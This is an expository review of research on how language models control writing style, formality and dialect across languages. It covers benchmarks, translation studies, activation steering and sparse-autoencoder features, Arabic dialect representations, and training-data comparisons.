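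### How grammar becomes a measure of style

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares the English and Czech of 16 models with human writing, using a method that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts grammatical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs or second-person pronouns. A statistical technique called factor analysis then finds groups of features that tend to be common or rare in the same texts, and linguists interpret each group as a dimension of style. For example, stories tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either, so linguists interpret that group as narrative against non-narrative. Biber's model reduces 67 English features to six dimensions, and a separate Czech model reduces 137 features to eight. Each text gets a score on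 every dimension.

The human texts came from many genres, including fiction, press and academic writing. The researchers split 500 English and 676 Czech samples after the first 500 words, according to a companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025). Each model continued the first part, and the rest of the human text was the standard for comparison. Assistant models were also told to continue in the same manner and style, while base models received only the text.

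On each dimension, a model's shift from human style is:

shift = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part)

Dividing by the standard error accounts for how human texts also change style as they go on. If a model's texts differ from the human ones by 3 points on average and the standard error is 0.3, the shift is 10. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. A model with a shift of 10 on each of the six English dimensions would score √600, or about 24.5.

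### English against Czech

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. In Czech, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, which the worst models in English barely exceeded.

Some of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated. Czech has eight dimensions, so a shift of 10 on each gives 28.3, compared with 24.5 in English. Czech also has more texts, which lowers the standard error and raises its scores by about another 16% if the texts vary equally in both languages. Together, these effects would inflate Czech scores by about a third, so a Czech 40 corresponds to an English score of about 30, which is still far from the best English result. But several models sometimes wrote English or a mixture of languages when they should have written Czech, and any such text left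 in the data would distort the counts of Czech grammatical features.

Within each language, most models differed from the human texts in the same way. Their English was more informational and less personal, and it spelled out references that people leave to context. Their Czech was more factual and contained fewer forms that address the reader.

These average shifts describe a model's default tendencies, not how well it controls style. A model that continues every text in the same middling style will make casual texts too formal and formal texts too casual, and these errors can cancel to give an average shift of zero. A model that makes every text slightly too formal but preserves the differences between them would have a larger shift, although it responds to style much better. Plots of individual texts can distinguish the two cases. For the post-trained Llama, they show a group of English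 continuations with similar scores on two dimensions, regardless of how the originals scored, which means the model failed to respond to the style of those openings.

### Base models and assistants

In English, base models generally matched human style better than assistants did. Besides Llama, OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 did well, particularly on the dimension for spelled-out references, where most other models failed. Llama's base and assistant versions offer the fairest comparison because they share pretraining, but their prompts still differed. The assistants' instruction also asked for at least 5,000 words and said the text need not be factually correct.

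Prompts can change a model's default style considerably. Milička and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt (standing instructions hidden from the user) that reportedly defined the ChatGPT assistant. Its English then resembled GPT-4's more than its own under the short prompt. With the long prompt, it ranked near the bottom in English but in the top quarter in Czech. A deployed model's default style therefore depends on its operator's instructions as well as its training.

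The advantage of base models was found only in English. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable Czech, so the Czech comparison relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that simply continues text. This version had also been post-trained, and its overall Czech score was similar to the chat version's. Its English score was very good at a temperature of 1 but second to last at 0, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that temperature has no systematic effect. As with Arabic dialect, the evidence about post-training comes from very few model families.

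### Does style survive translation?

In translation, the source text provides a style cue even if the user gives no instruction. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* tested six systems on politeness, intimacy and formality. The researchers trained a separate scoring model for each language and style on texts that native speakers had rated. The style alignment score is the correlation between the originals' scores and their translations' scores. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

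Google Translate had the highest average, 0.58. The researchers tested GPT-4 with a plain request to translate, with an instruction to preserve the style, and with five examples of native writing in a suitable style.

| Style | Translated into | Plain request | Told to preserve style | Given native examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | English | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Politeness | Spanish | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
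| Politeness | Chinese | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Politeness | Japanese | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Formality | English | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Formality | French | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Formality | Italian | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Formality | Brazilian Portuguese | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The paper concludes that style suffers most in translations into non-Western languages, in which it includes Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4's results fit this conclusion for politeness in Japanese and for intimacy in Chinese (0.28) and Portuguese (0.29), but not for formality, where French and English scored lowest. The study covers only high-resource languages, so it provides no evidence about languages like Bengali.

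The instruction to preserve style reduced the politeness gap between English and Japanese from 0.22 to 0.05, and the examples removed it. GPT-4 could evidently convey more politeness in Japanese than it did by default. The scores may exaggerate the value of the examples, because these came from the same collections as the texts used to train the scoring models. Bilingual speakers preferred the translations made with examples to those made with the instruction alone, but only 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality.

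Translations were also more neutral than native writing, with politeness scores that varied less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.23 for native Spanish and 0.20 for native Japanese and Chinese, compared with 0.14 for GPT-4's plain translations in Spanish and 0.10 for those in the other two languages. Some of this narrowing may come from the scoring models, which tend to predict scores near the average when their predictions are uncertain.

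A correlation can't detect such flattening, because it stays the same if every difference shrinks in proportion. The average change in a translation's style for each point of change in the original is:

response = correlation × (spread of translations / spread of originals)

If the correlation is 0.5 and the translations vary half as much in politeness as the originals, the response is 0.25. This means that when one English message is 0.4 points more polite than another, its translation is only 0.1 points more polite on average. The correlation also stays the same if a system makes every translation too polite by the same amount.

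### Telling the model who the text is for

Merx and colleagues tested whether a description of the audience and purpose changes a translation's register. Their main test had 504 English sentences, each with a short instruction that Gemini 3 Flash drafted and a person revised. For "I am glad that you agree", the instruction described a sarcastic chat between two friends. Adding it changed Gemma 3 27B's French translation from the formal *vous* to the casual *tu*.

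Gemini 3 Flash also rated how well each translation suited its instruction, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the correlation between these ratings and those of one native speaker per language, who rated 160 translations.

| Language | Gemma 3 27B: without | Gemma 3 27B: with | Gemma 4 31B: without | Gemma 4 31B: with | Judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.0 | 98.3 | 89.1 | 99.0 | 0.82 |
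| Indonesian | 83.4 | 98.6 | 82.8 | 98.8 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 90.7 | 96.9 | 92.9 | 98.7 | 0.57 |
| Khmer | 72.3 | 80.2 | 84.2 | 94.8 | 0.54 |
| Javanese | 77.2 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 95.9 | 0.66 |

Instructions helped in all five languages, but the judge's weaker agreement with people makes the Khmer and Ukrainian figures less certain. The Khmer annotator gave one translation full marks for meaning but only 50 for suitability because the tone was too harsh. The judge and the translators also came from the same company, although Qwen3.5 27B, a Chinese model, gained a similar amount under the same judge. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, often failed when given the instructions. With them, the share of its Javanese outputs that were in the wrong language or weren't translations rose from 7.0% to 45.5%.

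In a second test with 997 passages per language, instructions improved Gemma 3 27B's translations into all but one of more than 50 languages. The judge's suitability ratings rose by 16.9 points on average, but no native speakers checked the judge in most of these languages.

The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that languages with more resources benefit more. In head-to-head comparisons, Gemma 3 27B's instructed translations won more often in French (72%) than in Khmer (57%), but Gemma 4 31B's won slightly less often in French (64%) than in Khmer (67%). The paper also names Gujarati and Zulu as languages that benefit little, but Gemma 3 27B gained 17.8 points in Gujarati and 14.2 in Zulu, compared with 14.0 in French.

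A large gain can reflect an unsuitable default rather than good control. The judge always saw the instruction, even when the translator had not, so a default that happened to suit the purpose left little room for improvement. This probably explains why Gemma 3 27B gained 16.5 points on conversations but only 2.5 on how-to texts. High-resource languages with elaborate politeness, such as Arabic and Japanese, gained 20 to 28 points in the larger test, which may be because their defaults were less suitable.

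Merx and colleagues also tested the situation ("a conversation between two female friends") and the style request ("use casual, colloquial language") separately. In French, either one alone provided about two-thirds of the benefit of the full instruction. In Javanese, the situation provided 42% and the style request 79%. Gemma 3 27B was apparently better at writing casual Javanese when asked to than at recognizing when a situation called for it.

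### When a default becomes a control problem

Suppose a model writes formally 90% of the time by default in two languages. In the first, it writes formally after 95% of formal requests and 5% of informal ones, a control difference of 90 points. In the second, the shares are 95% and 60%, a control difference of 35 points. The defaults are identical, but a user who asks for casual text in the second language will often get formal text. A default becomes a control problem when it persists after users ask for something else, or when they have to ask more forcefully in one language than in another. GPT-4o had this problem when it repeatedly returned to Modern Standard Arabic during a chat in Egyptian Arabic.

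Merx and colleagues measured default and control in the same model using CoCoA-MT, a translation dataset in which people marked the words that make a sentence formal or informal. A program can check for these words, so the test needs no model judge. Gemma 3 27B translated with no instruction, with a brief naming the register, audience and setting, and with a description of a situation that only implied the register. The control differences below come from doubling the paper's average accuracy and subtracting 100.

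| Language | Formal by default: small talk | Formal by default: call centre | Control difference: brief | Control difference: situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0% | 29% | 97 | 77 |
| Italian | 1% | 29% | 95 | 91 |
| Spanish | 3% | 56% | 94 | 82 |
| German | 11% | 78% | 87 | 95 |
| Japanese | 37% | 70% | 59 | 70 |
| French | 66% | 95% | 58 | 95 |
| Hindi | 68% | 95% | 42 | 86 |

The brief had the least effect in the three languages with the most formal small talk, so the default may have persisted there despite the instruction. But the described situations worked well in French and Hindi, so the model was able to change register in both. Perhaps the audience and setting in the briefs sometimes suggested a different register from the one the briefs named. The shorter instruction, which named only the register, produced an average control difference of 90 points.

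These figures leave out translations that contain none of the marked words. In the situation test, the program could score only 39% of the Japanese translations, compared with 81% of the Dutch ones, so the Japanese result is the least reliable.

The defaults also mattered to users who gave no style instruction. Across the seven languages, the more formal the model's small talk was, the worse the judge rated its translations of social media posts when the prompt gave no such instruction. There was no such relationship for news, where formality is appropriate.

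A low score can also reflect a difference in social norms. Merx and colleagues expected one situation, a public online forum where two people have just met, to call for formality. Gemma used formal language there in 90% of scorable Hindi translations but only 7% of German ones, although it always wrote formal German when told to. Strangers online usually address each other informally in German, so the informal translations were probably appropriate. After seeing the results, they replaced this situation with a professional conference, and the table uses the revised version.

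### Claude's manner in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) described how three Claude models behaved in 309,815 real conversations. The sample included only subjective tasks, such as requests for advice, and gave equal weight to the 20 languages that people use most on Claude.ai. A model labelled each reply with the values it expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy, from a list of 339. Anthropic then reduced these labels to four axes, much as Biber reduced grammatical features to dimensions.

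Claude's style differed most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and praised people's ideas more. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most accommodating in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

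According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's behaviour that remains after allowing for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias in the labelling with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule it out. If Sonnet labels Hindi replies as warm more readily than equally warm Russian ones, the labelling causes some of the difference. Warmth also isn't the same as informality, since a Hindi reply can be both warm and very respectful.

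Some of what Anthropic calls differences in the values Claude expresses may be responses to how people write. The analysis did not control for the user's tone, and mirroring the user's tone and formality was one of Sonnet 4.6's distinctive behaviors. If people write more warmly in Hindi than in Russian, a model that adapts equally well in both languages will look warmer in Hindi. The study also didn't test whether users could change Claude's manner by asking for blunter or gentler feedback, and Anthropic lists how reliably it can steer these values as an open question.

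## Evidence from inside the models

A model that replies in the wrong register may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it but fail to use it. The output looks the same in both cases, but the first model needs more training text, while a better prompt or different post-training might be enough for the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers read and alter the numbers a model computes as it writes. Their results suggest that models represent informality in partly the same way across languages, but that this helps little in a language the model writes poorly.

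### Activations, features and steering

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model's layers update one after another. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If casual and formal texts tend to land in different parts of that space, subtracting the average formal point from the average casual point gives a direction from formal to casual.

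Steering adds this direction to the activations while the model writes:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation for one token at one layer, v is the steering vector, α sets the strength, and h' is the altered activation that the next layer receives. A negative α reverses the direction of the change. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that casual texts averaged (6, 5) and formal texts (2, 5). The steering vector would be the difference, (4, 0). With α at 0.5, an activation of (3, 1) would become (5, 1). The first number moves towards the casual average, while the second stays the same because its average is the same for both kinds of text.

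Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a model that writes good casual text when steered must already have had that ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the steering vector may be bad. Steering also bypasses the user's instruction, so it tests what a model can produce but not whether it follows instructions.

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Because only a few are active at a time, researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. Each feature also has a direction, which can serve as a steering vector.

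### Slang in three languages

*A Universal Vibe?* looked for features of informal language in Google's Gemma 2 9B, using sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer. The researchers collected about 8,600 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian, with the same words used literally in some and as slang in others. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a big fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". A feature that only recognises the word "fire" would respond to both.

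They scored each feature by how much more often it was active in slang:

difference = P(active given slang use) − P(active given literal use)

One feature in layer 20 was active for 40.7% of the English slang tokens and 1.0% of the literal ones, a difference of about 40 points. For the same feature, the difference was 42 points in Russian and 13 in Hebrew. This measure has the same form as the control difference, but it compares text the model reads instead of text it writes.

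The researchers then took the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. In layer 20, ten features were in all three lists, 30 were in two and 210 were in only one. Layer 9 gave almost the same split, with nine in all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The overlap is therefore not due to chance, but most of the top features that distinguish slang in one language are not among the top features in the other two.

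The shared features may also respond to something other than register. "Fire" as slang is praise, and the most frequent Russian terms, which include the words for "bomb" and "gun", also tend to express strong opinions when used as slang. Some of the words that the two strongest features promote, such as "dudes" and "homie", suggest informality, but "awesome" and "coolest" could equally reflect enthusiasm. The researchers acknowledge that slang and literal uses differ in meaning, emotion and social stance as well as register.

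### Steering formality in nine languages

To test whether the shared features affect writing, the researchers averaged the directions of the ten shared features from layer 20 into one steering vector. Gemma then completed 20 sentence openings, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes", in nine languages and at six steering strengths (α). GPT-4o-mini scored the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. The table gives the correlation between α and these scores. A negative figure means that the text became less formal as α rose.

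| Language | Used to find the features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.51 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.51 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.40 |
| Japanese | No | −0.51 |
| Thai | No | −0.50 |
| German | No | −0.46 |
| Amharic | No | −0.44 |
| Hindi | No | −0.43 |
| Georgian | No | −0.33 |

In the six languages not used to find the features, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Most of the change came from steering towards informality. Vectors made from random features had almost no effect in English and German, so disturbing the model does not by itself make it casual. The informal completions also used local expressions. Asked to finish a sentence about a film, the steered model called it *bomba* ("a blast") in Russian and "really fun" in Hebrew.

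The ranking of the languages means little because, with 120 completions per language, even the gap between Japanese and Georgian could be due to chance. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.62 overall, and nobody checked the judge's scores in five of the nine languages. But random errors by the judge would only weaken the correlations, so moderate agreement is no reason to doubt that steering worked.

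A more serious problem is that about 10% of the completions were in the wrong language, usually English, and this happened more often when the vector pushed towards informality. The correlations include these completions, so if the judge rated the English ones as casual, some of the apparent success came from switching to English. That can't explain the results in Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, where more than 95% of the completions stayed in the right language, but it may have inflated the results in some other languages.

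One feature inside the model responded to slang in Hebrew and Russian but not in English, yet it made the model more likely to produce English words such as "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna". The researchers suggest that the shared representation may be partly an English one that the model also uses for other languages. If so, a language poorly connected to English inside the model would benefit less from it.

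All of this evidence concerns slang in one model with 9 billion parameters. Hindi and Japanese also mark formality through pronouns and verb forms, and a single formality score doesn't show whether steering changed those consistently. The experiment suggests that Gemma has a general representation of casualness that works across languages, but it provides no evidence that such a model could keep to *tui*, the most familiar Bengali "you", through a whole letter.

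### Vectors from English speech

The slang examples differ in meaning as well as register. *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* (Leino and Karlgren, 2025) instead compares passages with the same content. A language model, Mistral Large 2, rewrote each of 157 informal passages from English podcasts twice, once in a more formal style and once in an exaggeratedly jolly one. Subtracting one version's activations from another's should therefore leave mainly the difference in style.

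They added the resulting vectors to Poro, a Finnish and English chat model with 34 billion parameters, while it answered questions in both languages. This is a demanding test because Finnish is unrelated to English. They conclude that the vectors can control style across the two languages, although the results depend on choices such as which layers to alter.

Mistral Large 2 also judged the answers by choosing which of two better fitted the intended style. It may have favoured the kind of formal or jolly writing it had produced itself. A preference for the steered answer shows only that the style moved in the right direction, and a Finnish speaker might still find the result odd.

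### Spanish gains more than Bengali

Neither experiment included Spanish or Bengali. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) covered both, along with English, Chinese, German and Italian. Like casual speech, figurative language depends on expressions that don't translate word for word, though it is not a register. The researchers built vectors by subtracting the activations for plain image captions from those for idioms, metaphors, irony or sarcasm. Four models then continued other captions without instructions about style, and another model judged whether the intended figure of speech appeared.

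Vectors from one language often worked in another. Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and language pair, they raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. In Qwen3 8B, vectors built from Bengali text raised this share in other languages by 18.9 percentage points on average, but vectors from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. The model could evidently distinguish figurative from plain text when reading Bengali but could not use that distinction when writing in Bengali.

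Liu and colleagues also split each language's vector into the part that points in the same direction as the average of the other languages' vectors and the remainder, which is specific to that language. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the intended figure for two of the four models. The last column shows the results of prompting for the figure directly, without steering.

| Model and language | Unsteered | Own vector | Average of other languages | Language-specific part | Direct request |
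|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B, English | 19.8 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 18.4 | 91.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B, Spanish | 17.2 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 15.3 | 94.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, Bengali | 8.3 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 61.1 |

In English and Spanish, the average of the other languages' vectors worked better than the language's own vector, and the language-specific part had no useful effect. In Bengali, however, the language's own vector beat the average in all four models, and in Ministral even the language-specific part did. What these models share across languages seems to fit Spanish much better than Bengali.

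The last column helps show whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't use it by default. Ministral produced few figures of speech in Bengali by default but produced them 61% of the time when asked, so it mostly had the ability. Qwen3 8B managed only 21% when asked, and no vector brought it above 3%, which looks more like a gap in ability. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but they fail in Bengali to very different degrees and possibly for different reasons.

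The direct request worked far better than steering in every row. Steering is useful here for testing what a model has learned, but asking directly is the better way to get a metaphor.

Two weaknesses limit these results. The judge scored 76 out of 100 for recognising metaphors in Bengali, compared with 90 in English, so it may have missed some of the Bengali figures of speech. Steering Qwen3 8B with vectors from other languages also raised the share of mostly incoherent outputs from 1.5% to 20.9%.

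The vectors may also capture more than the intended figure of speech, because captions are flat descriptions of photographs, while idioms and irony come from livelier kinds of writing. In a check on English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues steered with vectors for the wrong figures of speech and still got nearly three-quarters of the gain that the right vectors produced. Much of what transfers between languages may therefore be a general move away from caption style, which would make the study more relevant to register but less informative about metaphor.

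### When a vector breaks the output

A shared direction can also do harm if it is too strong for the language. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) steered three small base models to continue neutral sentences positively or negatively. They built one vector from lists of positive and negative English words, and another from similar lists in 11 languages. An output counted as a success only if it had the right sentiment and language. The table gives success rates in percent.

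| Language | Gemma 3 4B: English vector | Gemma 3 4B: multilingual vector | Llama 3.2 3B: English vector | Llama 3.2 3B: multilingual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 94.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| German | 90.7 | 90.5 | 53.8 | 53.4 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 82.0 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 | 19.6 | 20.4 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 37.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
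| Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The English vector worked much less well in lower-resource languages. The multilingual vector, which the paper presents as the remedy, clearly helped in only a few cases, such as Basque and Hausa in Gemma. In the three languages the researchers class as low-resource, it made a difference of less than two points in eight of nine comparisons, and in three of those it did worse. If the main problem were that the vector came from English, adding ten other languages should have helped more. It seems more likely that these small models struggle to write Javanese or Sundanese at all.

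At higher strengths, some outputs became incoherent, which Laurent and colleagues call linguistic collapse. They suggest that the vector's length is the cause. In Gemma, the multilingual vector was about two and a half times as long as is typical for Javanese. In the formula h' = h + αv, a very long v outweighs h, which carries the information about what the model was going to write and in which language. In Qwen3 and Llama, collapse was more common with the English vector, and the researchers think that averaging over many languages helps by producing a shorter vector.

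This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by shortening the vector for Javanese and checking whether the collapse disappears. As a related safeguard, Leino and Karlgren rescaled each altered activation to its original length, so that steering changed only its direction.

Sentiment is also easier to control than register. A model can make a sentence positive by adding one cheerful word, but making a Javanese sentence polite requires changing much of its vocabulary. The word lists were machine-translated from English, and the study did not cover French, Spanish, Arabic or Bengali. It is therefore more useful as a caution about transferring vectors to lower-resource languages than as a measurement of style control in them.

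### Is standard Arabic dominant inside the model?

Models tend to answer in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), possibly because they process every dialect as a kind of MSA and then have trouble returning to the dialect when they write. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this explanation on five models, including BLOOM. They used MADAR, a collection of travel phrases that expresses each sentence in MSA and the dialects of 25 cities.

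For each token, the researchers estimated how strongly its activation pointed to each variety, then calculated how much of this probability a given variety attracted from all the others. If no variety dominated, each should attract about 1/26, or 3.8%. If the model routed dialects through Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the figure for MSA should be much higher. In every layer, the figures stayed close to 3.8% for all varieties, including MSA.

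The varieties also overlapped heavily. The researchers grouped the activations into clusters and scored how well these matched the real varieties, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.1 in the model mGPT and 0.2 in BLOOM, well below the scores for separate languages. But the activations still held some information about dialect, since a simple classifier could identify the variety better than chance.

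A failure to find dominance is weaker evidence than a positive finding. The method detects dominance between separate languages, which suggests it works in principle. But it compares tokens at the same position in parallel sentences, and translations into different dialects often differ in length and word order. Sallouh and colleagues used at most 400 sentences per variety and describe their findings as exploratory.

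### Overlap as an obstacle

Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the dominance of MSA inside a model limits its dialect output. They used the same travel phrases, but they changed the model instead of only observing it. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to rewrite sentences between MSA and dialect, and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

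total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.01 × overlap with MSA

Training adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible. To measure the overlap, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish MSA from the dialects and used it to find the directions in the activations that identify MSA. The penalty grew with the size of each activation's component along those directions. Because the directions shift as the model learns, the researchers re-estimated them during training.

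The metric chrF++ scored the rewrites from 0 to 100 by how many of their short sequences of letters and words matched a reference.

| Dialect | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 16.9 | 21.8 |
| Doha | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| Beirut | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Rabat | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| Tunis | 17.9 | 17.8 |

The average gain was about two points, and the model became worse at standard Arabic. This supports the idea that overlap with standard Arabic makes dialect harder to write, at least for Egyptian and Gulf Arabic. But the model is tiny, and its scores were low even with the penalty. The comparison also can't show that standard Arabic specifically was the obstacle, because a penalty on unrelated directions might also have improved training.

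Elshabrawy and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. Among the four models they examined without fine-tuning, the two best at writing dialect, Qwen3 14B and Aya Expanse 8B, separated the dialects more clearly in their middle layers. But within each model, dialects whose activations pointed in a direction closer to that of MSA tended to get better scores. They conclude that a model's representation of a dialect must be similar enough to that of MSA for the model to reuse what it knows from MSA, but separate enough to preserve what is distinctive about the dialect.

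The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that dialects and MSA overlap inside models. Sallouh and colleagues add that the overlap is mutual, with no particular bias towards MSA, while Elshabrawy and colleagues show that reducing it can help. A model can confuse two varieties without processing one through the other. If the confusion is mutual, something else must explain why it usually results in MSA rather than dialect, and the balance of the training data is an obvious candidate.

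*From FusHa to Folk* (2026) provides a little more evidence that the varieties need different representations. It compared small models built for MSA with others built for single dialects. Even when the models read the same sentences, the similarity between their activations never exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical, though models trained separately can differ for many reasons.

### Steering a model into dialect

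Pushing a model's activations towards a dialect is the most direct test of whether the model has learned that dialect but doesn't use it. Elozeiri and colleagues did this with two Arabic assistants, ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B, using vectors derived from the difference between dialect and MSA versions of the MADAR sentences. The table gives ADI2 scores for the requested country's dialect, in percent. The user wrote in dialect in the first three columns and in MSA in the last.

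| Model and dialect | No help | Instruction to use the dialect | Steering | Steering, MSA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 30.6 | 63.1 | 51.2 | 21.5 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 16.8 | 51.8 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 9.4 | 26.0 | 15.6 | 8.0 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 3.6 | 19.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.8 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 5.9 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 2.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 10.2 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.6 | 15.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
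| Fanar, Saudi | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Without an instruction or steering, Fanar hardly wrote any Egyptian Arabic, even when users wrote in it. Either an instruction or a steering vector raised its score to about 38%, so it had clearly already learned a good deal of the dialect. ALLaM continued in dialect on its own after only 10 to 20 steered tokens, which suggests that it would often write dialect if its response started that way.

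Elozeiri and colleagues also tried amplifying only the individual units inside the model that were active mainly for particular dialects. This raised the scores for Egyptian and Moroccan when the prompt was already in dialect, but had no effect when it was in MSA. The selected units accounted for only 5% to 21% of the direction that the steering vectors used, so most of what distinguishes a dialect is spread across many units, and no small set of them controls it.

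The selected units differed sharply between MSA and the dialects. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap between two dialects averaged 0.40 in ALLaM and 0.55 in Fanar, but the overlap between a dialect and MSA averaged only 0.09 and 0.14. Sallouh and colleagues, in contrast, found heavy overlap. The results probably differ because Elozeiri and colleagues deliberately picked the most selective units, less than 1% of the total, while Sallouh and colleagues looked at whole activations. The two studies also used different models.

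Human raters mostly confirmed the benefit of steering. Two native speakers per dialect rated fluency, coherence and authenticity without knowing which model had written each reply. For ALLaM, the average rating rose in all four dialects. For Fanar, it rose in Egyptian and Syrian, fell slightly in Saudi, and fell from 3.0 to 2.7 out of 5 in Moroccan, where the replies sounded more Moroccan but less fluent and coherent. By contrast, a model judge's score for the same Moroccan replies had risen from 2.9 to 4.1.

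Saudi Arabic in Fanar is the clearest candidate for a dialect that a model lacks. ADI2 reached only 2.8% with the instruction and 1.0% with steering. When human raters scored the replies' closeness to MSA on a five-point scale, steering lowered the Saudi score only from 4.7 to 4.6, compared with a drop from 5.0 to 2.4 for Egyptian. Steering may have failed partly because the researchers tuned the vector's layer and strength only for Egyptian and Moroccan, but that can't explain why the plain instruction failed too.

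## How far training data explains the gap

Training data probably explains much of the gap between standard and dialectal Arabic, but which registers the data covers seems to matter more than how much data there is. There is less evidence for other languages, because researchers have rarely changed a model's training data and then measured its control over style.

Training data could explain the gap in three ways, each of which predicts a different pattern. If the cause is too little text, models should control style less well in languages with less training text. If the cause is text that covers too few registers, errors should lean towards the dominant register, even in languages with plenty of text. If the cause is post-training examples that are mostly English or formal, an assistant should control style less well than the base model it came from.

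### The amount of text

Ersoy and colleagues list how much text in each language was used to train XGLM and BLOOM, which allows a rough test of whether training data explains the gap. The table shows those amounts, in gibibytes (GiB, about a billion bytes each), next to the control differences from the 2023 experiment.

| Language | BLOOM: GiB | BLOOM: share | BLOOM: control difference | XGLM: GiB | XGLM: share | XGLM: control difference |
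|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 452 | 30.0% | 21.6 | 3,324 | 45.7% | 19.1 |
| French | 194 | 12.9% | −7.5 | 304 | 4.2% | 29.6 |
| Spanish | 163 | 10.8% | 80.6 | 364 | 5.0% | 62.7 |
| Arabic | 70 | 4.6% | 44.6 | 64 | 0.9% | 65.3 |
| Bengali | 17 | 1.15% | 65.9 | 11 | 0.15% | 74.3 |

Ersoy and colleagues put Arabic's share of BLOOM's corpus at 4.34%, but the sizes they list give 4.6%. Those sizes also imply a total of about 1.6 terabytes, which agrees with *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023).

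A rank correlation shows how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of languages, and d is the difference between a language's rank by corpus size and its rank by control difference. In XGLM, d is 4 for English and Bengali, 2 for Arabic, and 1 for Spanish and French. The squares of d add up to 38, so the correlation is 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. In BLOOM, the correlation is −0.6. If more text led to better control, both correlations should be positive.

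However, five languages are too few to prove the opposite. They can appear in 120 orders, and 42 of these would give a correlation at least as strong as BLOOM's, whether positive or negative. Ten would give one at least as strong as XGLM's, so a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

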